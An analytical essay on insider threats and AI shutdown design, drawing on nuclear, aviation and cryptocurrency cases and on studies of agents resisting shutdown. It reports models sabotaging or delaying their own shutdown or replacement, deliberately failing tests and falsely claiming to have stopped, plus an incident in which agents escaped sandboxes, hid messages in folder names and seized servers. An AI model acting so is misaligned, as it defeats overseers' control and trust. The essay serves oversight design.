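From 1975 to 1990, commanders removed about 66,000 people. Drug abuse accounted for 30 per cent of the removals, and mental, physical or character traits for another 20. The rest involved courts martial and convictions, poor attitude, alcohol and negligence. None of these categories shows how many people had tried to misuse a weapon.

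A removal rate depends on how many people are unfit, how many of those their commanders notice, and how strict the standard is. So a rate of 3 per cent could mean that 3 per cent were unfit and commanders caught them all, or that 6 per cent were unfit and commanders caught half. Abrams considered whether the fall in the 1980s reflected laxer enforcement or better initial screening, and attributed most of it to the drug tests and "zero tolerance" policy that the military introduced in 1981.

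He also concluded from the 1990 figure that at least 1,900 unstable people were working in the nuclear forces at any one time. That doesn't follow, because 1,900 is the number removed over a whole year. If commanders took six months on average to notice them, about 950 would have been on duty on a given day. Unstable people whom nobody ever noticed would add to that number, but the figures don't count them.

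Removal also does not prove that someone was dangerous. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017) reports that in 2016 the Air Force reviewed 3,167 security staff whom the programme had earlier removed or rejected, and 2,628 (83 per cent) regained their eligibility. Some may have been excluded for medical problems that had since healed. The Energy Department ran a parallel scheme for its own nuclear staff. *Personnel Security Assurance Program*, a profile of the years 1992 to 2000, states that doubts about loyalty, trustworthiness or reliability generally accounted for fewer than 5 per cent of each year's removals. Most removals were for administrative reasons, such as retirement and late paperwork. If an AI company announced that it had removed 3 per cent of its key-holders but did not give the reasons, the public would learn very little from the figure.

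The programme also failed to identify four certified servicemen with links to the Bangor submarine base in Washington State who killed themselves or others in 1989 and January 1990. One was a missile technician whose shipmates knew that he drank heavily, carried an unregistered handgun and claimed to be a trained assassin. His superiors learned none of this before he shot three people dead. GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992) cites a Pentagon official who said that supervisors rarely learned of problems through reports from peers. None of the four men misused a nuclear weapon, so the cases are evidence against the screening but do not show how well the locks and the two-person rule would have worked.

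### False stops at Doel and Twitter

On 5 August 2014, someone at the Doel nuclear power station in Belgium manually opened a valve that lets staff drain the steam turbine's lubricating oil into an emergency tank if there is a fire. There was no fire, and nobody had ordered the valve opened. VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism* reported that about 65,000 litres ran out in 37 minutes. The turbine seized as the oil pressure fell, and the Doel 4 reactor shut down automatically.

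World Nuclear News' *Doel 4 shuts down after worker action* (2014) reported within days of the shutdown that the regulators suspected a deliberate act by a worker. Prosecutors then considered whether it was terrorism. The investigation ended after seven years without a conclusion, according to The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion*. The operator Electrabel's own account, *Doel 4*, confirms that nobody identified the culprit. The reactor was out of service until 19 December, while Belgium was struggling to generate enough electricity, and an early estimate put the repairs at 30 million euros.

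The automatic shutdown at Doel worked as its designers intended. The saboteur didn't need access to it, because using another safety device to damage the turbine triggered it. A k-of-n rule on shutdown orders would not stop this kind of attack on an AI system, since an insider without any key could interfere with a data centre's cooling or feed false readings to a monitor that halts the system automatically. Access to cooling controls and monitor inputs therefore also needs to be restricted and logged. Doel also shows that companies can't rely much on the fear of being caught to deter insiders, since years of police investigation did not identify the saboteur, even though entry to the site was controlled.

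On 2 November 2017, a customer support worker at Twitter deactivated President Donald Trump's personal account. Twitter restored it after 11 minutes. The company first blamed human error by an employee, then disclosed that it was the employee's last day. The worker, a contractor, later told TechCrunch that a user had reported the account and that he had started the deactivation without expecting it to go through.

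Support staff have to close abusive accounts quickly, which is a good reason to let one person do it. The same permission evidently covered an account with a worldwide audience. An AI company can decide how many people must approve a shutdown order based on what it would stop. For example, one person on duty might be able to suspend a single agent, while halting a service that hospitals use might require two.

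In the sabotage study that Bunn and Sagan cite, 92 per cent of the attacks followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, a demotion or a dispute. A company can withdraw a departing key-holder's approval rights before their last day without removing their email or other ordinary access.

### Germanwings and the locked door

On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 left the cockpit. The co-pilot set the autopilot to descend and kept the door locked. The captain called over the intercom and then tried to break the door down. About ten minutes after he left, the aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

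Airlines fitted armoured cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A crew member outside could request entry on a keypad, and an emergency code would open the door if the pilots had lost consciousness. Hijackers might force a flight attendant to reveal the code, so a switch in the cockpit allowed whoever was inside to override it and refuse entry. The door had to open for the crew and stay shut against hijackers, a version of the always/never dilemma that the designers resolved by trusting the person already inside.

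An AI company that fears forged shutdown orders might let its operations team temporarily block outside orders while it checks whether they are genuine. If one member of the team can do this alone, that person can keep the system running against everyone else's wishes. Requiring two people to impose the block, making it expire after a few minutes, and leaving cloud operators a separate way to cut off the computers would each reduce this risk. These measures would also give a forger more opportunities, which is why the airlines' designers let one insider keep outsiders out.

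The French accident investigators found that the co-pilot had consulted several doctors in the preceding months, and that one had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment two weeks before the crash. None of them told the airline or the aviation authorities. German law protected medical confidentiality, and a pilot who admitted to such an illness could lose his career and most of his income. The investigators also found that on the flight out to Barcelona that morning, while the captain was away from the cockpit, the co-pilot had briefly selected a dangerously low altitude several times. The flight recorder stored these selections, but nobody reads a recorder between two flights on the same morning. Logs of an AI shutdown mechanism would also give no warning if engineers opened them only after an incident.

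Three days after the crash, the European Union's aviation safety agency advised airlines to keep two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. American airlines already did this by having a flight attendant take the place of a pilot who stepped out. This was weaker than the nuclear two-person rule, because an attendant might not notice a wrong setting. But an attendant could open the door, which would have given the captain a chance to intervene.

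The agency relaxed its advice in 2016 and let airlines decide after assessing their own risks. In 2017 Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, and other German airlines dropped the rule. They argued that changing places kept the armoured door open longer and more often, which gave an attacker in the cabin a better chance. Pilots deliberately crash airliners so rarely that no airline could measure whether the rule had prevented any such crash, so the airlines had to use judgement to weigh two small risks. A company deciding how many people must be present in an AI control room would be in the same position.

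### When several keys amount to one

In 2004 robbers took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast, whose vault opened only if two managers worked together. The robbers, dressed as policemen, went to both managers' homes and held their families hostage, and the managers opened the vault. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers with taking part willingly, and a court acquitted him. The two-person rule made the robbery harder because the gang needed two sets of hostages, but nothing prevented the gang from taking both on the same night.

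The largest thefts from k-of-n systems have involved cryptocurrency, where software enforces the rule exactly. The thieves were outsiders who deceived or impersonated insiders. Ronin, a payment network for the online game *Axie Infinity*, let any five of nine key-holders approve a withdrawal of users' deposits. On paper, this met the 2b + 1 condition for b = 4 corrupt holders. In March 2022, thieves obtained five approvals and took more than $600 million.

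Sky Mavis, the company that made the game, held four of the nine keys. A fifth belonged to a separate body that represented the players. In November 2021 that body allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf because the company was struggling with a surge of users. The arrangement ended the following month, but nobody revoked the permission. Thieves who broke into Sky Mavis's systems the next spring could therefore produce all five signatures they needed. Nobody noticed the theft for six days, until a user could not withdraw money.

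Suppose a thief has a 5 per cent chance of getting into any one key-holder's systems. If all nine holders were independent, the chance of obtaining at least five keys would be about one in 30,000. Because five approvals were available from one company, the chance would be one in 20, the same as that of getting into the company's systems.

Ronin's operators responded by requiring eight of the nine keys to approve a withdrawal, up from five. That makes theft harder, but it also lets any two key holders block a withdrawal, and Sky Mavis, which held four keys, could block one alone. A delayed withdrawal does limited harm, but if the same rule applied to shutdown orders, any two insiders with keys could prevent a shutdown.

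At Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, the keys did belong to different people. On 21 February 2025, several of them signed an instruction that looked like a routine transfer between the company's own accounts but gave thieves control of one of those accounts. The thieves took about $1.5 billion. American authorities attributed both this theft and the one at Ronin to North Korea.

The thieves robbed Bybit without stealing any signing keys. They compromised the computer of a developer at Safe, which supplied the signing software, and altered the web page on which Bybit's staff reviewed transactions. The page showed every signer the expected transfer but sent a different transaction to be signed. The signers relied on the page because the devices that held the keys did not display the details in an easily readable form. The thieves restored the original page within minutes of the theft, so an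 inspection that evening would have found nothing wrong.

| Case | Formal rule | What the thieves had to defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Bank, 2004 | Two managers together | Two families, through one coordinated kidnapping |
| Ronin, 2022 | Five of nine keys | One company's systems |
| Bybit, 2025 | Several signers | One supplier's web page |

In each case there were more keys than independent judgements. At Ronin, four keys and a forgotten permission let whoever controlled Sky Mavis produce all the required approvals. Bybit's signers each made a decision, but they all relied on the same false evidence, so asking ten more people to look at that page would have added almost nothing. A better measure is the smallest number of separate break-ins, bribes, threats or lies needed to get the required approvals, which was one for both Ronin and Bybit.

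An AI company can apply this measure to its own list of key-holders. Three executives who rely on the same console to describe the orders they approve may amount to a single key-holder, because the console could show a restart of a test system while the command restarts the dangerous one. At least one key-holder should be able to understand the actual command and should read it on equipment that a different supplier maintains. This takes longer, which is easier to accept for a restart than for a stop.

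### What protection costs in trust and speed

*Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (Cappelli, Moore and Shimeall, 2005) recommends separating duties, giving each employee only the access the job requires, logging what employees do online, and taking extra care with system administrators. The cases support all this advice, but each measure has drawbacks, some of which affect a shutdown mechanism unusually strongly.

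Vetting can lead people to hide their problems. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the threat of suspension and removal under the nuclear Personnel Reliability Program had created an environment of distrust, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Defense Science Board*. The Germanwings co-pilot had similar reasons to stay silent. The nuclear programme tries to counter this by separating suspension from permanent decertification and treating neither as a punishment. Suspension takes someone off duty without starting removal proceedings. An AI company could likewise let a key-holder step aside for a month on full pay, without explaining why to colleagues.

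The power to suspend people can itself be abused, though. In the nuclear programme, one official decides whether to suspend someone. A chief executive with that power over the key-holders could wait until the morning of a shutdown vote and suspend the two most likely to approve the shutdown. Someone outside the company should therefore choose the replacements from a list drawn up in advance.

Pairing works best when the two people have little in common. The nuclear manual forbids a two-person team in which both hold only interim certification, because neither has been fully checked. Rotating the pairs makes it harder for two people to become confident enough to conspire, but colleagues who know each other well are also quicker to notice when something is wrong. The larger drawback of pairing is delay. Requiring two people to be present to copy the model weights, repair the shutdown controls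 or approve a restart is somewhat inconvenient, but requiring two for an emergency stop at night may mean that nobody can act until the second person wakes up.

Monitoring depends on someone having the time and the will to respond. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters cut through the fences at Y-12 and reached a building that held enough uranium for thousands of weapons. They set off several alarms, but a new detection system was producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, the cameras for checking them had been broken for months, and the guards had grown tired of investigating. The people doing the monitoring may also be compromised. Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Russia, searched the bureau's database for his name to find out whether anyone suspected him. The staff who read the logs of a shutdown mechanism should not be able to edit them, and someone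 else should review their searches.

Without separation of duties, one employee can alter a live system unchecked, as happened in 2025 with unauthorised changes to the instructions of xAI's chatbot. Even where duties are separated, the separation tends to break down when people are busy. Ronin had separate key-holders but gave up part of that separation to serve its customers faster. An AI company under similar pressure will want exceptions too, and some will be reasonable. If each exception expires automatically after a few days, and renewing it requires the same approvals as granting it, forgetting to revoke it does no harm.

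## Whether an AI system will accept being shut down: models and experiments

An AI agent that holds passwords and runs other programs is an insider too. It can work against a shutdown without a bribe or a grievance, because it can't finish its task once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes this point and uses a simple game to work out when a machine would still gain by leaving its off switch alone.

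### When it pays a machine to defer

The game has two players, a human and a robot whose only aim is to benefit the human. The robot is considering an action but is unsure whether it would help. It can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off (which is worth zero), or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits for a human who always judges correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching itself off, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

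Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e, which falls below 2 when e exceeds 0.4. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the threshold is the robot's chance of being wrong. A robot that is 95 per cent sure of its action gains by bypassing any overseer who errs more than 5 per cent of the time. Sometimes people would want the robot to bypass the overseer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the analysis to humans who are not fully rational and concludes that a robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

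Possible corruption adds another source of error to the robot's calculation. Suppose an honest overseer errs 10 per cent of the time and a corrupt one always makes the wrong choice. In the first example, the robot does better by resisting shutdown if it thinks the chance that its overseer is corrupt is above one in three. Someone who wanted to keep the robot running could therefore try to persuade it that its overseers were corrupt. A robot built to obey whoever controls the switch avoids that problem, but it obeys a corrupt person as readily as an honest one.

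Dividing the power to stop the robot among several overseers also helps here. If three overseers each err independently 10 per cent of the time, their majority decision is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. The robot then gains by deferring unless it is more than 97.2 per cent sure that its action is right, compared with 90 per cent for a single overseer.

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) sets the more demanding goal of an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, never tries to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise does its job well. Thornley proves that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) replies that the proof describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat what it finds on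 a walk, but drops it when told to. A request also carries information, because a person who urgently asks for a halt has probably seen a danger. This is a good reply when the people giving orders are honest, but a corrupt insider's request looks just as urgent, so the agent also needs a way to check who sent it.

### The maths-problem experiment

The best-known experiment on real models comes from Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risky behaviour in AI systems. In the design Thorstad describes, the researchers gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a message that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut it down. If the model still managed to answer later problems, the researchers counted it as resisting. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of trials.

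Instructions greatly changed these rates. When the prompt told the models to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67 per cent when the prompt added that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, and 2 per cent when the prompt put shutdown above every other instruction.

Critics concluded that the models had received two conflicting orders and guessed wrongly which one mattered more. When a team at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to comply, resistance fell to zero, and it stayed there when the team added that the models would be wiped and replaced. Thorstad also points out that no trial involved serious harm, and that with clear instructions most of the remaining resistance came from one model.

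The critics' explanation fits these results better than a survival drive does, since a model protecting itself should have resisted more when it faced deletion. But their explanation is less reassuring for anyone who relies on the shutdown, because whoever writes an agent's instructions is also an insider. That person could have raised GPT-5's resistance from zero to around 90 per cent by deleting the sentence about shutdown, without touching the shutdown controls. Changes to an agent's instructions therefore need the same approvals as changes to those controls.

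### Genuine orders and planted ones

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models and measured both kinds of error. They inserted a shutdown request into records of AI agents working on programming tasks and recorded what the model did next. The model could ask a control program to check whether the request carried the trusted operator's digital signature. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply with 0.8 per cent of requests during software repairs, 1.4 per cent in sessions recorded with real developers and 3.6 per cent during command-line tasks.

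The researchers also ran a smaller set of tests without signatures. In some, they planted a shutdown request that the agent should not obey inside a file or database result it was reading. The table gives the results for command-line tasks.

| Model | Did not comply with a genuine request, signature check available | Did not comply with a genuine request, no signature check | Stopped for a planted request, no signature check |
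|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

Without signatures, the models had to resolve the always/never dilemma themselves. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always stopped, including for strangers. Qwen never obeyed a planted request but ignored almost half the genuine ones. With only 32 planted requests per model, the test can't distinguish a model that obeyed 12 from one that obeyed 15, but the difference between 26 and none is not chance. Adding the signature check made every model except DeepSeek more likely to obey a genuine request. However, a signature only shows which key signed the order, so it doesn't protect against an insider who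 holds the key.

Uncertainty about the sender can't explain all the failures. In the developer sessions, 60.8 per cent of the failures came after the control program had confirmed the signature. Some models wrote that the task came first. Others received a warning that the budget was nearly spent and an order to stop, but treated the warning as a reason to work faster.

Even a low failure rate matters when a company runs many agents. At GPT-5.6-Sol's rate of 0.3 per cent, a shutdown order to 1,000 agents would leave about three still working. Four models complied in all 3,000 of their developer tests, but those tests reused 50 recorded sessions. At 95 per cent confidence, the true failure rate is below 0.1 per cent if the tests were independent, but could be nearly 6 per cent of sessions if compliance depends mainly on the kind of session. Fable 5, one of the four, ignored 23 per cent of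 unsigned requests in the command-line tasks.

Biyani and colleagues also note that they tested only what happens once a shutdown request arrives. An agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score.

### Agents that agree to stop and carry on

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents more opportunity to resist. In each of its 142 scenarios, a simulated person leaves an agent to carry out a decision about itself, such as shutting down or handing its work to a replacement. The study compared what the agent wrote with a log of what it did. It counted an episode as self-preservation if the agent acted to prevent, delay or reverse the decision, whatever its reason.

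Fifteen models showed self-preservation in 26.4 per cent of 6,944 episodes. In 70 per cent of those episodes, or about 18 per cent of the total, the required step never happened. Self-preservation rates ran from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so an older model's rate is weak evidence about its successor's. Models from the same company also differed, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 61 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 among the lowest.

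These figures are much higher than those in ShutdownMod, partly because the scenarios were designed to tempt the agent and left the decision to it. The scoring was also strict. Claude Haiku 5.5 handed the decision back to the person in 43 per cent of its self-preservation cases. The researchers counted this as delay, but many operators would welcome it. The 26.4 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents resist in ordinary use. Comparisons between conditions within the study are more informative.

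When the agent had to take the step itself, it prevented the outcome in 82 per cent of self-preservation cases. When the step was already scheduled and would happen unless the agent interfered, the agent prevented it in fewer than half. This is some evidence for permission-to-run designs, in which stopping is the default.

Replacing permanent deletion with a restricted mode also cut the share of episodes in which the agent blocked the outcome, from 24 to 12 per cent. Keeping a model's weights after shutdown may therefore make it more likely to comply, as well as helping investigators. But the agents resisted most often, in 69 per cent of episodes, when asked to give up access or computing power, so an operator who plans to begin with a mild measure, such as throttling, should not rely on the agent to apply it.

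An agent's own report was poor evidence that it had stopped. In 35 per cent of self-preservation cases, the agent promised to take a step and never did, and in another 9 per cent it falsely claimed to have taken one. Operators need to confirm a shutdown by checking the servers and accounts.

The study also suggests that unclear instructions do not fully explain resistance. Agents deliberately failed a short knowledge test in 24 per cent of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5 per cent when the score had no such consequence. Concern for other people could have a larger effect. A coding agent asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10 per cent of episodes, and in 54 per cent when the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. In a case like that, the agent may have noticed something the operator missed. Backing up the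 notes first would prevent their loss and remove the agent's reason to resist.

AI systems are also poor judges of their own replacement. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most of the models tested did not judge an upgrade consistently once they were the system to be replaced, especially when the new model was only slightly better. One Claude Sonnet model had the lowest rate of bias, 3.5 per cent. In SurvAIval, agents asked to shut down a related agent, such as another copy of the same model, directly intervened in 70 per cent of their self-preservation cases. A company that uses AI key-holders should therefore not let a model vote on stopping its own copies.

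### Stopping an agent with text it reads

The victims of a hostile agent usually have no access to the program that runs it. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) tested whether a website could stop such an agent by including text that tells it to halt. The paper's benchmark, KILLBENCH, uses 550 harmful requests, ranging from harassment to collecting personal data. The text appeared on the second page the agent opened, and a trial counted as a success if the agent halted as soon as it read the text. The success rates exclude agents that had already refused the task.

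They also gave an agent 250 legitimate tasks on pages containing the same texts. The success rates below are averages over several models and set-ups, but the results for legitimate tasks come from GPT-5.2 alone.

| Text on the page | Hostile agents stopped | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
| Message found by automated search | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Handwritten command to stop | 46.3% | 0.8% |
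| Legal warning | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| String of characters optimised on another model | 3.7% | 48.4% |

At best, the message found by automated search stopped 98 per cent of attempts by one version of Grok. It worked only 16.4 per cent of the time against agents instructed to ignore such messages. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences are unreliable. No text stopped hostile agents without also disrupting legitimate ones. With the most successful message, the legitimate agent failed to complete 72 per cent of the tasks it would otherwise have completed.

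Success rates in practice would be lower, because Lee and colleagues made sure that the agent saw the text. If an agent opened the right page and kept the text in view 80 per cent of the time, a success rate of 47 per cent would fall to 38 per cent.

A stop of this kind works only if the model reads the text, understands it and acts on it. Whoever controls the agent's instructions can interfere with any of these steps, and anyone who can edit a page the model reads can cause a false stop. A control outside the model, such as revoking the agent's credentials, doesn't need the model's cooperation. A compromised insider can still sabotage that control, but has to get access to it first.

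### Making shutdown the system's goal

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) considers making shutdown an AI system's main goal and useful work its second. The system would run inside two nested sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments. Developers would deliberately make the inner sandbox weak enough that a system with any ability they found worrying could escape it. The shutdown button would be just outside the inner sandbox, within a much stronger outer one. A system would do its work unless it was capable enough to reach the button, in which case it would press it.

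Conitzer sketches a proof that this would prevent anyone from creating a dangerous system, but it needs four assumptions:

- Every dangerous ability comes with an easier way out of the inner sandbox.
- Developers test systems of intermediate ability before building stronger ones.
- A system that can reach the button presses it immediately.
- People then stop building stronger systems.

He calls these assumptions rather strong. The third could fail if training gives the system a goal other than the intended one, or if the system makes large changes to the world before shutting down. The fourth depends on companies resisting the temptation to restart the system with a stronger inner sandbox.

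The design can also cause false stops. Conitzer imagines a system that works well for so long that people come to depend on it, and then it finds a way to the button and shuts down. If it learned how from a newly published discovery, older models brought in as replacements might shut down too, a common-cause failure. He suggests choosing escape routes that a system either finds at once or never finds. A system might also waste time looking for the button, though he thinks developers could make it give up soon.

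A system that seeks shutdown may try to manipulate people into pressing the button. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, argue that this objection, which earlier researchers had raised, is not so serious. Compromised insiders make the problem worse. Conitzer mentions promising the system a shutdown in return for good work. If that promise motivates the system, anyone able to press the button can also promise shutdown in return for sabotage.

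Another approach is to make the agent indifferent to how long it runs. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents in small grid-based games to collect as many coins as possible in whatever time they had, without favouring longer games over shorter ones. Such an agent has no reason to block a shutdown or to cause one. Thorstad objects that the agent will often choose a short game even when a longer one would let it collect far more coins, while people usually want a useful system to keep working.

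### Vetting an AI agent like an employee

Martin, a former head of Britain's personnel security authority, and Mercer, of the Alan Turing Institute, asked which methods used on human insiders would work on AI. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) divides the methods into those used before trusting someone, those used afterwards, and foundations such as clear responsibility and a good security culture. Most of the foundations transfer to AI unchanged. The table lists some of the other methods.

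| Stage | Human insider | AI insider |
|---|---|---|
| Before access | Identity, criminal record, work history, interview | Tests before deployment, documentation, training data, reputation |
| During access | Access limits, monitoring, reporting channels, disciplinary action | Access limits, monitoring, reporting channels, decommissioning |
| On leaving | Exit procedures | None listed |

Vetting an AI system is in some ways easier than vetting a person. Testers can use automation to question it thousands of times, and Martin and Mercer suggest that a thorough evaluation might take a day. But the results for one job may not apply to another. When the signature check was available, Qwen failed to comply with 0.9 per cent of shutdown requests during software repairs and 11.7 per cent during command-line tasks. A company should test an agent in the role it will have and test it again after every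 update, since Martin and Mercer warn that upgrades may get less scrutiny than the original system.

They also warn that AI agents, like long-serving employees, can accumulate access they no longer need. They recommend having models from different suppliers check one another's work. Copies of one model would be poor checks on each other because they would tend to fail together.

The gap in the table's last row now looks like a mistake, because an AI agent needs an exit procedure too. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, agents behaved differently when they learned that they faced deletion. Martin and Mercer thought an AI system unlikely to turn hostile just because someone was about to decommission it, reasoning that current models are not self-aware, but the experiments show that self-awareness doesn't matter here, since the agents' behavior changed, whatever the cause. An agent's operators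 should withdraw its access themselves, before anything it can read mentions the replacement.

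## How AI companies have stopped their own systems in practice

Someone has to notice a problem and decide to act before an AI system is ordered to shut down. This took weeks at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. OpenAI and Hugging Face have published enough detail to reconstruct that case almost hour by hour. Less is public about events at Anthropic and xAI.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

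OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, many of them without internet access. In early 2026 the sandboxes shared a software package service, Artifactory. In May, agents in training began using it to leave notes for one another, and by 26 May they had used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed the notes and the internet access, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the next incident in July did not know about the notes.

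On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's internal network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a program through a known weakness. They found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other machines. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop, because they had found the cause and judged it tolerable. A compromised employee who wanted to protect the test could have given the same advice and left the same written record.

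A week later the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. Responders found signs that an intruder had gained administrator rights, so they took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within a day. The rebuild had wiped the old messages, but OpenAI had trained some of the agents while the old message board existed, and it was still running a model that had learned to look for such channels. The agents soon made a new board by writing messages in folder names.

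### From the attack to the stop

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained administrator access to parts of its systems. Hugging Face noticed because its security software uses a language model to pick out suspicious signals. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff closed the weaknesses the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Staff could block the agents' access but could not switch them off, because they were running on OpenAI's computers.

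It is unclear how much Hugging Face contributed to ending the attack. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators did not know.

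On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, just after 5 a.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, its monitoring tool flagged unusual use of Artifactory credentials. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the stop, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, took full control of a machine, and created an administrator account. One agent solved its assigned exercise three minutes before the stop began.

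OpenAI connected the two incidents on 20 July. Its staff had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI carried out the stop in stages.

| Date | What OpenAI stopped or cut off |
|---|---|
| 19 July | Began stopping the active ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Blocked new ExploitGym runs, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 package repositories used for messages, and cut the sandboxes' outbound network access |
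| By 23 July | Reported that everything using the main model's family had shut down, and locked the weights |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and inference related to the main model and to models derived from it |
| 29 July | Shut down one more version from the same family |

On 28 July OpenAI (2026) announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and barred researchers from using it. The next day, staff shut down another, little-used checkpoint (a version saved during training) from the same family. The announcement may have been accurate about the model it described, but this checkpoint had kept running for six days after the reported shutdown. Whoever certifies that a system is off needs a complete list of its versions and where they run, and OpenAI evidently lacked one. It has since been developing tools to find and halt tests across the company by agent, task or type.

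Stopping a model does not delete what it stored. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. Responders therefore had to rebuild machines and replace keys as well as end the runs.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an immediate pause on research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools connected to the internet. OpenAI also suspended reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It then restarted workloads one at a time, prioritizing safety research. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. These measures disrupted OpenAI's research, but the company reports no effect on its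 customers or products. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for the investigation alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

Hugging Face wanted AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator handling attack code from an attacker. It instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own computers. A company that investigates incidents with its own model could face a similar problem, because it may have to switch that model off during the emergency. It needs a tested substitute that does not depend on the system under investigation.

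### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

After the incident, OpenAI introduced a layered monitoring system. Inexpensive detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step. They pass anything worrying to more expensive AI investigators, which examine the agent's reasoning, its use of tools and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

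Under the new rule, the on-call staff on 27 June would have needed a reason to let the test continue, rather than a reason to stop it. Saying they knew the cause would not have been enough, because the alarm was real. A pause then would have come two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If the rule had applied to the alert on 19 July, the deadline would have been 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. Both comparisons assume that the alerts would have counted as severe.

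OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight about this incident, so the estimate is much weaker evidence of how the monitor would perform against behaviour nobody at OpenAI has seen before.

OpenAI also wants to depend less on staff responding to alerts. It is building a way to terminate tests automatically if staff don't respond within a short period, and its stated end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Speed matters because the agents inside Hugging Face took less than 13 hours to go from running code in one place to administrator-level control across several groups of machines. The attack happened mostly over a weekend, and OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends too. Hugging Face has since changed its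 alerts so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day.

Automatic termination would also prevent a compromised responder from protecting a run by ignoring the page. The responder could still declare the alarm false, and if one person can do that alone, a single compromised responder could defeat the rule. A safer version would let any one responder pause the activity but require people from two different teams to dismiss the alarm.

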